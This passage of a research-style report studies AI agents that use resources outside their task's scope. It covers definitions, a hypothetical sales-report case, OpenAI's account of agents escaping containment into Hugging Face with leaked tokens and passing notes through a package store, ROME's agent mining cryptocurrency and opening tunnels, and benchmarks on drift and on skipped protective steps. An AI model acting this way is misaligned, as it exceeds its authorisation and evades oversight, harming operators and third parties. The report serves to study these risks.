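# Unanticipated tool use and resource discovery by autonomous AI agents

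## What counts as unanticipated tool use

Unanticipated tool use occurs when an autonomous AI agent finds and uses a file, script, password, network connection or service that its operator never described to it. For example, a programming agent might find an old helper script in a project folder and run it, or find another service's password and log in with it. In both cases the agent uses something it found to get past an obstacle, but running the script saves the operator some work, while using the password may be a security breach. The difference is whether the agent was authorised to do it, and operators rarely write down everything that a task does and does not authorise.

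### How an agent works

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a developer runs it in a loop inside a program called a harness. The harness sends the model the operator's instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the arguments it takes. The model then writes a tool call, which is a request to use one of these tools, for example to open a file or query a database. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats, without a person approving each step, until the model writes a final answer or the harness stops it.

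The word "agent" refers to a model and its harness together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating both working together. The transcript is the full record of a run, including the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its calls and their results. Some developers write "scaffold" instead of "harness", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) tries to clear up this and other confusion over terms. The operator sets the agent up, and the user gives it the task. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes these roles but notes that a single developer can fill both.

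Tools range from narrow ones, such as a tool that returns the weather for a named city, to general ones, such as a shell, which runs commands typed as text. The harness lists the shell as a single tool whose only argument is free text. But with that text an agent can start any program on the machine, open any file the account may read and contact any server the network allows. The text can also contain a new program that the agent writes on the spot.

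Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which a second model approves or blocks risky commands in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, switching the mode on removes standing permissions that effectively let the agent run arbitrary code, such as blanket shell access and unrestricted use of script interpreters. Narrow permissions, such as one to run a code formatter, remain. The company concedes that any such list will be incomplete.

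What an agent can reach through a shell depends largely on its credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a given user or service. An agent commonly starts with its user's credentials. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) describes this arrangement on scientific supercomputers, where an agent inherits the researcher's access to files and to the job scheduler. If a researcher who belongs to projects A and B asks for help with a failed job in A, the agent can also read B's data, because the account has more access than the task requires. If the agent does read B's data, the system's logs will show only permitted activity by that researcher. People also leave credentials in scripts and settings files, and each one that an agent picks up may give it access to another service.

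A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what an agent can affect. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. The agent can still use anything inside the sandbox, whether or not the task calls for it.

### Described, authorised, reachable

This report distinguishes three sets of resources. Described resources are the tools, files, accounts and services that the operator tells the agent about. Authorised resources are those that the agent is permitted to use for the task. These and the permitted actions make up the task's scope, whether or not anyone has written it down. Reachable resources are everything that the agent can read, run or contact from where it operates.

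Writers on AI governance already use terms close to "reachable". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "affordances" for the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to an AI system, and suggests using permissions to narrow those that a task makes unavoidable. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it can access, and favors assessing capabilities over assessing individual tools. Both definitions depend on what the system has access to, regardless of what anyone told it.

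A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. One Monday, the program that produces a company's weekly report of sales by region stops with an error. It fails because 12 of the company's 60 salespeople joined recently and are missing from the file that assigns each person to a region. The operator asks an agent to repair the report and says she will check the figures before anyone else receives them. She tells it about three tools: a shell that opens in the report's folder, a read-only connection to the sales database, and a mailing tool that sends the finished report to its 40 subscribers.

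The agent can reach four more resources through the shell. The folder contains a log of earlier runs and a script, left by a former colleague, that rebuilds the region file from the sales database. The report's settings file contains a token for the payroll service, which somebody pasted there long ago for another purpose. The personnel department keeps a folder on the shared drive that every account can open because of an oversight. The operator described three of the seven resources the agent can reach.

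| | Authorised for this task | Not authorised for this task |
|---|---|---|
| **Described** | Shell in the report's folder; sales database | Mailing tool |
| **Not described** | Old region script; log of earlier runs | Payroll token; personnel folder |

Running the old script is unanticipated tool use, and a competent colleague would have done the same. The operator described the mailing tool, but using it to send the report before she has checked it would still be out of scope. If she treated her tool list as the limit of the task, she would misjudge three of the seven resources by forbidding the script and the log and allowing the mailing. If she treated everything within reach as permitted, she would also misjudge three, each time by allowing something she never meant to permit.

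The payroll token is an awkward case because an agent that uses it can produce a correct report. Payroll records show where all 60 people are based, so the agent can fill in the 12 missing regions. An operator checking the figures could not tell the result from the report that the old script would have produced. The agent does nothing wrong by seeing the token, since it has to open the settings file to look for the error. The problem is presenting the token to the payroll service. Authorisation applies to uses more than to objects, so a table that lists objects is a simplification.

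Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give an example that involves no hidden resource. A user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Deleting files in that folder is part of the task, but an agent that deletes all five has done something the user never authorized.

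### Drawing the boundary

Overreach is an agent's use of a resource outside its scope to pursue its task, without an attacker directing it. Cases in the bottom right cell of the table are both overreach and unanticipated tool use, but each can occur without the other. The old script is unanticipated but within scope, and the mailing is overreach with a tool that the operator supplied.

Researchers have not settled on a term. Qu and colleagues use "overeager" actions, and *SNARE* (2026), a later work on programming agents, uses the same term for cases where the agent completes the stated task and also does something unauthorised. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the category "scope creep", describes it as neither malicious nor a policy violation in the traditional sense, and lists only one paper under it.

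The most explicit definition comes from Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, who write the boundary of a task as

B = (D, T, S, H)

D is the data the agent may access, and T is the tools it may use. S is the extent of the task, which covers its purpose and the people and systems it may affect. (This is narrower than "scope" as defined above, which covers all of B.) H is time, meaning how long the agent may keep acting and whether it may leave anything running or stored afterwards. A run is a sequence of actions, a₁ to aₙ. The indicator φ(aᵢ, B) equals 1 if action aᵢ breaks the boundary and 0 otherwise. Authorisation drift has occurred if the sum of these values is greater than zero and the violation arose from the agent's own pursuit of the goal. One such violation is enough, even if every other action is correct and the agent completes the task.

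In the sales example, reading the personnel folder breaks D. Using the payroll token breaks T, and it also breaks D once the agent receives payroll records. Mailing the 40 subscribers breaks S. If the agent also set up an unrequested nightly job to keep the region file current, that would break H.

Cao and colleagues also give a reason for each violation. They borrow two of these reasons, purpose limitation and data minimisation, from European data protection law. An agent breaches purpose limitation if it uses data or tools for a purpose incompatible with the task, and data minimisation if it accesses clearly more than the task requires. An explicit prohibition is an instruction that the agent ignored. What they call an implicit red line is a high-risk action that nobody forbade but that a reasonable professional would confirm first. This last category is the least clear-cut because it rests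 on professional norms, about which careful professionals may disagree.

Other definitions differ. Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if the prompt doesn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a predefined list of sensitive places. An agent that browses the personnel folder without changing anything is therefore overeager only if the folder is on the list. Under Cao and colleagues' standard, the agent fails at data minimisation whether or not the folder is listed.

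Anthropic instructs the approval model in Claude Code to apply a stricter rule, treating anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to clean up branches (parallel versions of a program's code) does not authorise deleting a batch of them. Taken literally, the rule would bar the agent from using the old region script. Anthropic softens it by letting the agent read files and edit those inside the project without any check, and by listing exceptions for routine operations.

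A rule of that kind suits a filter that can send the agent back to try something else. The agent itself has to complete the task, and developers ask it to use judgment. Most of the disputed cases involve actions that the agent's instructions don't cover, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, explains that models need to understand human intentions well enough to act sensibly in such cases, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

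### Overreach and its neighbours

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines prompt injection as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives inside a web page, an email, a document or the result of a tool call. It would be indirect prompt injection if an intruder had planted a line in the log of earlier runs telling the agent to copy the payroll records, and the agent had complied. In the example, nobody planted anything, and the agent would go to payroll because payroll has the missing regions.

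This difference affects which remedies work. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions that turn up in documents and tool results as information, not commands. However well a model learns this, it offers little protection against overreach, which involves no planted instruction. On his weblog, software developer Simon Willison distinguishes accidental damage from smuggled instructions and worries more about the smuggled instructions.

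A system may be unable to distinguish an overreaching agent from a hijacked one. Li uses the phrase "hijacked authorized agent" for an agent that hostile text has redirected while its credentials stay valid. All of its commands pass the access checks, as an overreaching agent's do. Anthropic therefore designed its approval model to block a dangerous action whatever the cause.

The distinction between an attack and an agent's own initiative is also unclear in the test material that Cao and colleagues built. Their simulated tools return small pieces of data, called "triggers", that make an unauthorised next step look natural. One trigger is a counter showing that the organiser of a meeting has already created seven polls. It mentions no tool and contains no instruction, and Cao and colleagues reasonably deny that it is an injection. But another field in the same scenario marks a calendar invitation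 as recommended, and their guidelines for strengthening weak test cases allow a "suggested action" field in action-oriented language. Such a field is not an attack, because no attacker wrote it, but an agent that follows it is not quite acting on its own initiative either. In one run of this scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the invitations and saved a summary without being asked, then openly listed both as completed work in its closing message.

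Deliberate misuse begins with the user. If a user tells an agent to raid the payroll service and it complies, the agent has followed its instructions rather than exceeded them. Jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies, often serves this purpose. In a since-replaced version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) likewise distinguished harm caused by errors in carrying out a task from harm caused by following a user's or developer's instructions.

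Ordinary error is harder to distinguish from unanticipated tool use. Anthropic separates an overeager agent, which understands the goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve, from one that makes an honest mistake about what its action will affect, such as mistaking a shared database for a test copy. A reader can't always tell from a transcript which of the two happened. If an agent treated the payroll token as the report's own because it was in the report's settings file, a reader could see that as either an honest mistake or an excuse. Anthropic also lists a misaligned model, one pursuing a goal of its own, as a separate cause of dangerous actions, but wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time.

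People sometimes welcome an agent's resourcefulness. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy while working on a flight-booking problem in τ2-bench, a customer-service test. The model failed the test as written, but Anthropic considered its solution better for the user. A real airline might disagree, since an operator may never have authorised what a user welcomes.

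### The evidence and its weak points

Training records show the behaviour as it emerges, but developers own them and choose what to publish. Controlled experiments show what agents do when a shortcut is available, but not how often one is available. Cao and colleagues describe theirs as a stress test rather than an estimate of prevalence, and their detection rules miss any route they did not foresee. Incident reports describe real events, but there are few of them, and the company responsible often writes them. The reliability of replays depends on how faithfully researchers rebuild the original setting. Evidence from everyday use is limited to what somebody noticed and recorded, and Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions on which to test its approval model. Audits of an agent's access identify the actions available to it, but not which of them it would take.

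## What training records show

Automated search was finding undescribed resources long before anyone built agents from language models. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular electrical wave by itself. Layzell used a board with ten transistors and a grid of electronic switches that could connect them in different ways. An evolutionary algorithm generated the wirings by keeping the best-scoring designs and recombining them. A computer set up each wiring on the physical board and measured its output. The target was a 25 kHz wave. Transistor networks rarely oscillate by chance, so Layzell also gave credit for the strength of the output, even if the output was only noise.

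Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers. These signals held steady for the two milliseconds that a measurement took. Tracks on the printed circuit board served as the aerial. Other circuits oscillated until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring workbench, and in earlier experiments some worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that was measuring them. The algorithm had no information about this equipment and kept whatever raised the score. Bird and Layzell concluded that such a search can exploit any physical property of its surroundings that affects the circuit.

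The designers of a simulation write all its rules but may still not foresee what those rules allow. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and seekers scored the opposite. Agents were penalized for straying too far from the arena and received no reward for touching the objects.

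After about 25 million games of simulated hide-and-seek, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million games, the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb in. About 10 million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers expected no further strategies to emerge, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent could move the box it stood on by gripping it.

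Unlike the radio signals, which were a resource no one had described, the boxes were in plain view and only their use was unforeseen. The seekers discovered that use after the hiders had closed off an easier route.

### How rewards for outcomes reinforce a discovery

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. *Let It Flow* (2025), an Alibaba-affiliated team's technical report on an open-source agent called ROME, describes the usual cycle. The agent attempts a task, and a scoring program turns the whole transcript into a single number. A training program then uses the transcripts and scores to adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and the adjusted model starts the next round.

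Automated tests often determine the score for programming tasks, and they usually check only the finished program, not how the agent produced it. If an agent that can't solve a task as intended finds a copy of the answer and submits it, the tests pass. The high score applies to the entire transcript, including the search that led to the answer, so training makes similar searches more likely in similar situations. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

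A calculation with invented numbers shows why blocked tasks matter so much. A model makes 1,000 attempts at each of two tasks. On each task, it takes the intended route in 980 attempts and searches its surroundings for another way in the other 20. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The intended route works half the time on the first task but always fails on the second, because a file is missing. Searching works one time in ten on both. Many training methods compare each attempt with the average for the same task, so an attempt's weight in training is its score minus that average.

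| | Working task | Blocked task |
|---|---|---|
| Successes by the intended route | 490 of 980 | 0 of 980 |
| Successes by searching | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Average score | 0.492 | 0.002 |
| Total push towards the intended route | +7.84 | −1.96 |
| Total push towards searching | −7.84 | +1.96 |

Training discourages searching on the working task, where it does worse than average, but encourages it on the blocked task, where only two attempts in 1,000 succeed and both involve a search. Those rare successes are enough to start the effect. Without them, every attempt would score 0 and training would not push the model towards searching. Once the model searches in a tenth of its attempts at the blocked task, the push rises from 1.96 to 9.

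A failed download or missing file usually appears in the model's input, so training can produce a model that behaves as intended while everything works and starts searching when something breaks. If the input did not distinguish blocked tasks from working ones, blocked tasks would have to outnumber working ones by more than four to one before training favored searching overall.

Scoring the two successful searches at −1 would change the push from +1.96 to −1.96, but the scoring program would have to detect how the agent got its answer. *Let It Flow*, the ROME team's paper, also warns that brittle tests and ambiguous instructions can lead an agent to exploit weaknesses in the scoring instead of solving the task. The team filtered its training data in four stages, ending with a human check of a sample.

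### OpenAI's training runs of May 2026

The most detailed public account of such discoveries in training is a technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI reviewed its training records because, in July, OpenAI models under evaluation had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the training environments had no internet access, but agents could install software from a shared package store, an internal service that connected to the internet to fetch packages.

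On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that linked to several files on Google Drive. It could not open the links, which made the task effectively impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to make the package store fetch outside material for it. The attempt failed, but it left a file in the store. OpenAI's timeline dates the earliest known file of this kind to 20 April.

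Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, it considered that an agent in a different environment might have the file. It left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In the reasoning that OpenAI quotes, the agent rated the chance of success as "likely no". It could leave the note without breaking into anything because the shared credential OpenAI had given all these agents for installing packages also let them write files. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and the store gradually became an improvised message board.

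Also on 13 May, an agent from the same experiment needed the same file. Agents in this experiment had internet access through a controlled cache. When the agent couldn't find the file through public searches, it guessed that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face and looked for the file there, using a Hugging Face user's access token that was already public. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used six such tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small relay to other websites.

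OpenAI describes two more undated cases. In the first, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw that let it write files to where the hidden copy was stored, used this to get the original, and submitted that as its own work. OpenAI quotes a brief doubt from the agent's chain of thought: "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine."

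The other task took place on a social media site in the test environment. The agent had to publish a post whose "updated" time matched a specified value, but its interface offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser ran with full administrator rights. It used them to give itself the same rights, then changed the time directly. An agent could reasonably infer from the instruction that it had to set the time somehow, but the instruction gives less support for taking over the machine to do so.

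OpenAI reports that training rewarded the agent in both of these cases, the library and the post. Such rewards can turn an attempt to get past a blocked task into a habit. OpenAI does not give the scores for the spreadsheet task or the missing file, so those cases show only what agents try when a task is blocked.

### The rise in probing

To find out how common such behaviour had been, OpenAI used monitors to review the chain of thought, actions and final outputs in millions of past training and evaluation transcripts. What OpenAI calls "out-of-bounds infrastructure probing" became more frequent during one run that contributed to the model behind most of the July intrusion. OpenAI says this was mainly searching for hidden files or scoring code, inspecting network and system settings, and testing the limits of the tools provided. It was especially common when expected tools or internet access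 were missing or faulty, which fits the invented calculation above. OpenAI believes that rewards reinforced the probing and that this may have contributed to what the model did in July.

The size of the increase is hard to judge. The chart in the technical report covers only "some part of training", and OpenAI published the rates without full counts of the transcripts behind them. The category is also broad. Inspecting network settings to find out why a download failed is much less serious than taking administrator rights, and might not exceed the agent's scope at all.

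The monitor adds further uncertainty because OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. Such a monitor could recognise probing by a nearly finished model more reliably than the same model's clumsier attempts early in training, which would make the rise look steeper than it was. An increase in probing is still plausible, because OpenAI has specific cases in which probing succeeded. Repeating the run with the faulty tasks repaired would better test whether the rewards caused the increase.

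OpenAI found that in one training run the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply. The company thinks the behaviour spread from tasks in which agents have an official tool for working together.

OpenAI also chose which examples to publish, and nobody outside the company has confirmed its account of the training runs. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July events. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July and leaves the earlier training incidents out of its scope. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims.

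### Shortcuts that developers want

Penalising every shortcut would be a poor remedy because, as OpenAI points out, developers often want an intelligent agent to find hidden efficiencies. This makes it hard to decide which shortcuts to penalise in training. Most of the cheating OpenAI found was fairly ordinary, such as looking up an answer on a public website or in a project's version history. Programmers do both every day, but here both count as cheating because the model was supposed to work out the answer itself.

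The sales report in the previous section raises the same difficulty. A scoring program that penalised every use of an undescribed resource would teach the agent to avoid the old region script, but one that checked only the finished report would reward using the payroll token as highly as using the script.

Repairing blocked tasks would remove much of the pressure on agents to find workarounds, but it wouldn't settle which workarounds are acceptable. OpenAI tries to fix faulty training tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the scale of its runs make it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. It is now extending the use of reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour during training and setting thresholds for when it will intervene in a run.

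A developer could also reward an agent for stopping and reporting the obstacle. In the invented example, searching on the blocked task earns 0.1 on average, so a score of 0.2 for an honest report would make reporting the better choice until more than one search in five succeeded. However, a model rewarded for reporting obstacles may start to report them on tasks that are merely hard, such as the working task, where it succeeds only half the time.

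### Resource-seeking in theory

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that persist unless someone explicitly counteracts them, including a drive to acquire resources. The intuition is that money, computing power and access help with almost any goal, so an agent has a reason to want them even if its goal doesn't include them.

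Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this claim. They work with Markov decision processes, simplified worlds with a finite number of states, a reward attached to each state, and actions that lead from one state to another with fixed probabilities. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward that an agent starting in s can collect, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it starts. E is the average over many possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

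Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent must stay forever, has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The extra option raises the average even though the agent's goal is unspecified.

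Turner and colleagues compare two actions, the first of which leads to a copy of every option the second offers, plus further options. They prove that, under certain conditions, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second across all the ways of reshuffling the rewards among the states. Being shut down usually resembles a dead end, so for most reward functions an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best to avoid it.

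These results concern optimal policies, meaning the best possible behaviour for a given reward, and do not directly cover trained models. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the analysis to policies within a fixed margin of the optimum, but a developer would still have to show that a particular model falls within that margin. "Most reward functions" also means most of all possible reward functions, and developers do not choose theirs at random.

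The theory adds little to the explanation of OpenAI's cases. Those agents sought a particular file or time setting because a task required it, and rewards for outcomes account for this without any general tendency to gather resources.

### ROME and the training servers

The ROME team's experience looks closer to what the theory predicts, since computing power is useful for almost anything. *Let It Flow* reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. The violations included traffic consistent with cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal network resources. The team had noticed nothing unusual in the training curves before the firewall flagged the activity.

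The team initially suspected a misconfigured network rule or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused this traffic. In one case, it opened a remote-access tunnel from a cloud machine to an outside address. It also diverted graphics processors that the team had provided for training to mining cryptocurrency. The task prompts did not request either action, and neither was needed to complete the tasks.

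The matching timestamps and logged actions together make a good case that the agent caused the traffic, though the timestamps alone would be weak evidence. It is much less clear why the agent did so. The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. An instrumental action is one that helps achieve the agent's objective, but the team does not explain how mining could have raised a score on tasks that did not require it. Its account does not include transcripts of the episodes or say how many there were. The team rules out a request in the prompts, but does not describe any check for prompt injection through the files or packages that the agent handled. It also does not explain how the traffic got out, although its sandbox software can restrict each sandbox's network access separately.

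The team responded by adding security problems to its training material. It built tasks that tempt the agent to take an unsafe shortcut, such as altering protected system files to make a code edit easier, and paired them with example transcripts in which the agent takes a safe route.

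## Experiments that offer an unauthorised shortcut

The ROME team built tempting tasks to train its agent away from unsafe shortcuts. Other researchers build them to measure how often agents take the shortcut. They usually give the agent an ordinary task and a permitted way to finish it, then leave something useful but out of scope within reach, without planting any instructions to use it. In the sales report example, the old region script would be the permitted way and the payroll token would be the shortcut. A researcher could run that task 1,000 times and count the runs in which the agent used the token.

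The old script gives the agent a permitted way to complete the report. If the missing regions' data were available only from the payroll service, the experiment would show what an agent does when the alternative is failure. With both routes available, an agent that uses the token has passed over a legitimate one. Since an agent that does nothing never crosses a boundary, researchers also have to count completed tasks.

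### The Authorization Drift Benchmark

Cao and colleagues built the Authorization Drift Benchmark, published in November 2026, around this choice. It has 648 samples in seven domains, with IT and cloud computing making up 38% and data and research 28%. Each sample contains a user's request, simulated tools with invented data, and a list of tool calls that would cross the task's boundary.

In one illustration, a user asks for a summary of a quarterly financial report for the marketing team. One model opens the report, emails the summary and stops. Another finds a reference to an upcoming board meeting, opens the confidential minutes and adds the planned budgets to the email. Both models complete the task, but the second also reads and shares material the task didn't require.

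Language models did most of the construction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started from published "skills", written instructions that equip an agent for a kind of job. For each sample, it designed the tools, the shortest permitted route and at least five temptations, and a second stage turned the design into working code. Two other models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Llama-3.3-70B, then attempted the task four times each. A sample passed if at least one of the eight attempts included every tool call on the permitted route and at least two took a planned temptation. Claude revised samples that failed, and the two models tried them again, for up to three rounds of attempts in total. Humans reviewed the samples that still failed.

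Only 79 of the 647 samples that entered this process passed in the first round. In 89% of the failed rounds, too few attempts had crossed the boundary. The revision guidelines therefore allowed Claude to strengthen the hints in the tools' output, soften prohibitions in the request, or add a vague demand for quality, such as a tone that suits the relationship with the recipient. The average number of crossings in eight attempts rose from 1.0 to 2.0. This is a reasonable way to build a stress test, but it means the benchmark's results depend partly on how much its builders revised the samples to encourage crossings.

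Cao and colleagues score each run on two questions. The first is whether any tool call matches the list of violations, which a simple rule decides. The second is whether the agent completed the task, which another language model judges after the violating steps have been removed from the transcript, so that they can't earn credit. The two answers give four measures:

- **Drift rate** is the share of runs with at least one violation.
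- **Task success** is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task.
- **Compliant success** is the share of runs in which it completed the task without a violation.
- **Compliance-conditional success** is compliant success divided by one minus the drift rate, which gives the success rate among runs without a violation.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a task success of 0.923, a drift rate of 0.571 and a compliant success of 0.399. These three figures determine the rest of the table for 1,000 runs:

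| | No violation | At least one violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task completed** | 399 | 524 | 923 |
| **Task not completed** | 30 | 47 | 77 |
| **Total** | 429 | 571 | 1,000 |

Claude crossed the boundary in 524 of its 923 successful runs (57%). It completed the task about as often when it crossed the boundary (92% of runs) as when it did not (93%).

Whether Claude crossed the boundary depended mostly on the task and little on chance. Cao and colleagues ran each task four times. Claude crossed the boundary at least once on 66% of the tasks, and on those tasks it did so in about 86% of its runs.

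The violations also differ in seriousness, but a drift rate counts an unnecessary look at a customer record the same as an unrequested email to outsiders. Claude read data beyond the boundary in 45% of runs. Each of the other kinds of violation occurred in 13% to 15% of its runs: using a tool outside the boundary, widening the task, and leaving something stored or running afterwards. Across all models, agents tended to read excess data in the first half of a run, while gathering context. They widened the task later, often when the requested work was nearly finished.

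### Capability and drift

The benchmark covers 25,207 runs of 13 models from five families, including some runs in more elaborate harnesses. Models that completed more tasks also crossed the boundary more often, with a correlation of 0.86. The Llama models completed 27% to 63% of tasks and crossed the boundary in at most 17% of runs. The Mistral and MiniMax models completed 71% to 83% and crossed in 24% to 39%. Claude and the Qwen models completed more than 90% and crossed in 43% to 61%.

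Weak models cross the boundary less often partly because they do less of everything. Llama-4-Maverick crossed it in 3% of runs but completed only 27% of its tasks. Changing the harness had a similar effect on a stronger model. When Cao and colleagues put Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a harness that separates planning from execution, its drift rate fell from 61% to 8% and its task success from 93% to 24%.

Capability doesn't fully explain drift, though. The six models that completed more than 90% of tasks differed by 17 percentage points in drift, and the largest of them, Qwen3.5-397B, had the lowest rate. After adjusting for model family and domain, Cao and colleagues also found that successful runs had almost the same odds of containing a violation as unsuccessful ones (odds ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.84 to 1.24). The correlation therefore describes differences between models rather than individual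 runs, and gives no reason to think that crossing a boundary helps an agent succeed.

The high drift rates would mean little if agents had no other way to complete the tasks. To check this, Cao and colleagues ran eight models four times on each task, for up to 32 attempts per task. On 555 of the 644 tasks they analysed, or 86.18%, at least one attempt completed the task without a listed violation. Agents never completed 54 of the remaining 89 tasks, and completed the other 35 only with a violation.

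One clean success in 32 attempts is a lenient standard. On 98 of the 555 tasks, at most 10% of attempts were clean successes, and the average across all tasks was 34%. A human annotator audited 20 samples and found the permitted route feasible in only 14 (70%). With so few samples, the true share could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%.

Both results can be right because the annotator applied a stricter test. The annotator failed a route if it contained an unnecessary step or required a value the agent could not have known, even if another route was clean. But the annotator found the success criteria valid in only 14 of the 20 samples, which is more troubling because the 86% figure depends on those criteria to identify successes. Most tasks probably have a clean solution, but the exact share is uncertain.

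The choice of models creates another problem. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Llama-3.3-70B helped decide which samples were tempting enough, and each has the highest drift rate in its own family. This could be a coincidence, or the process may have favoured samples that tempted those two models in particular. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which designed the samples, is the only model in the study from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Among the most capable models, the evidence linking capability to drift comes from only that model and five from Qwen.

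### When a protective step fails

In the benchmark, the tools generally work and the agent does more than the task needs. A different kind of shortcut appears when something breaks. Suppose an agent must scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it, but the scanner is unavailable. The agent can try the scanner again, find an equivalent one, or stop and report the problem, or it can take the shortcut of uploading the report unscanned.

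Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested seven models on 12 tasks of this sort. Each task involved changing files, uploading them or querying a database, and required a protection first, such as backing up the original file or checking access rights. The researchers ran each task with no fault, with random faults, and with faults aimed at the protective service. They counted a downgrade when an agent met a fault and then carried out the sensitive operation without the protection. They checked for downgrades by inspecting the files, the uploads received and the queries executed, rather than relying on the agent's own account.

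Agents downgraded in 41 of 249 runs with targeted faults (16.5%) and in 9 of 247 runs with random faults (3.6%). In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed the task, so an operator who checked only the result would have missed the downgrade, just as the operator in the sales example would miss the use of the payroll token.

The gap between 16.5% and 3.6% overstates how much more a broken protection tempts agents than any other broken step. As Ma and colleagues point out, agents in the two groups did not encounter faults equally often. Agents also skipped the protection in 84 of 251 runs without any fault. GPT-4.1 mini had no downgrades after a fault, but only because it often ignored the protection from the start, as it did in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with targeted faults.

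In a second experiment, with four models and 1,296 runs, Ma and colleagues varied how the tool described what had happened, to test whether the agents had misunderstood the error. Clearer wording made almost no difference. Agents downgraded in 43 of 143 runs when the tool reported an outright failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete result, and 48 of 142 when it reported an unknown status. In 68 runs, agents kept planning unprotected operations even after a verification tool had returned a genuine negative result.

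Some models downgraded more often when the service was set to fail repeatedly. DeepSeek V4 Pro downgraded in 7 of 36 runs when the service was set to fail once, 16 when set to fail twice and 20 when set to fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend, downgrading in 13, 10 and 11 runs.

Ma and colleagues treat these faults as something an attacker could cause, for instance by using up a shared quota, and propose an enforcement system called ARGUS in response. Services also fail without an attacker, and the agent then faces the same choice. The OpenAI models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so their individual rates are weak evidence about newer models.

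### Choosing more power than the task needs

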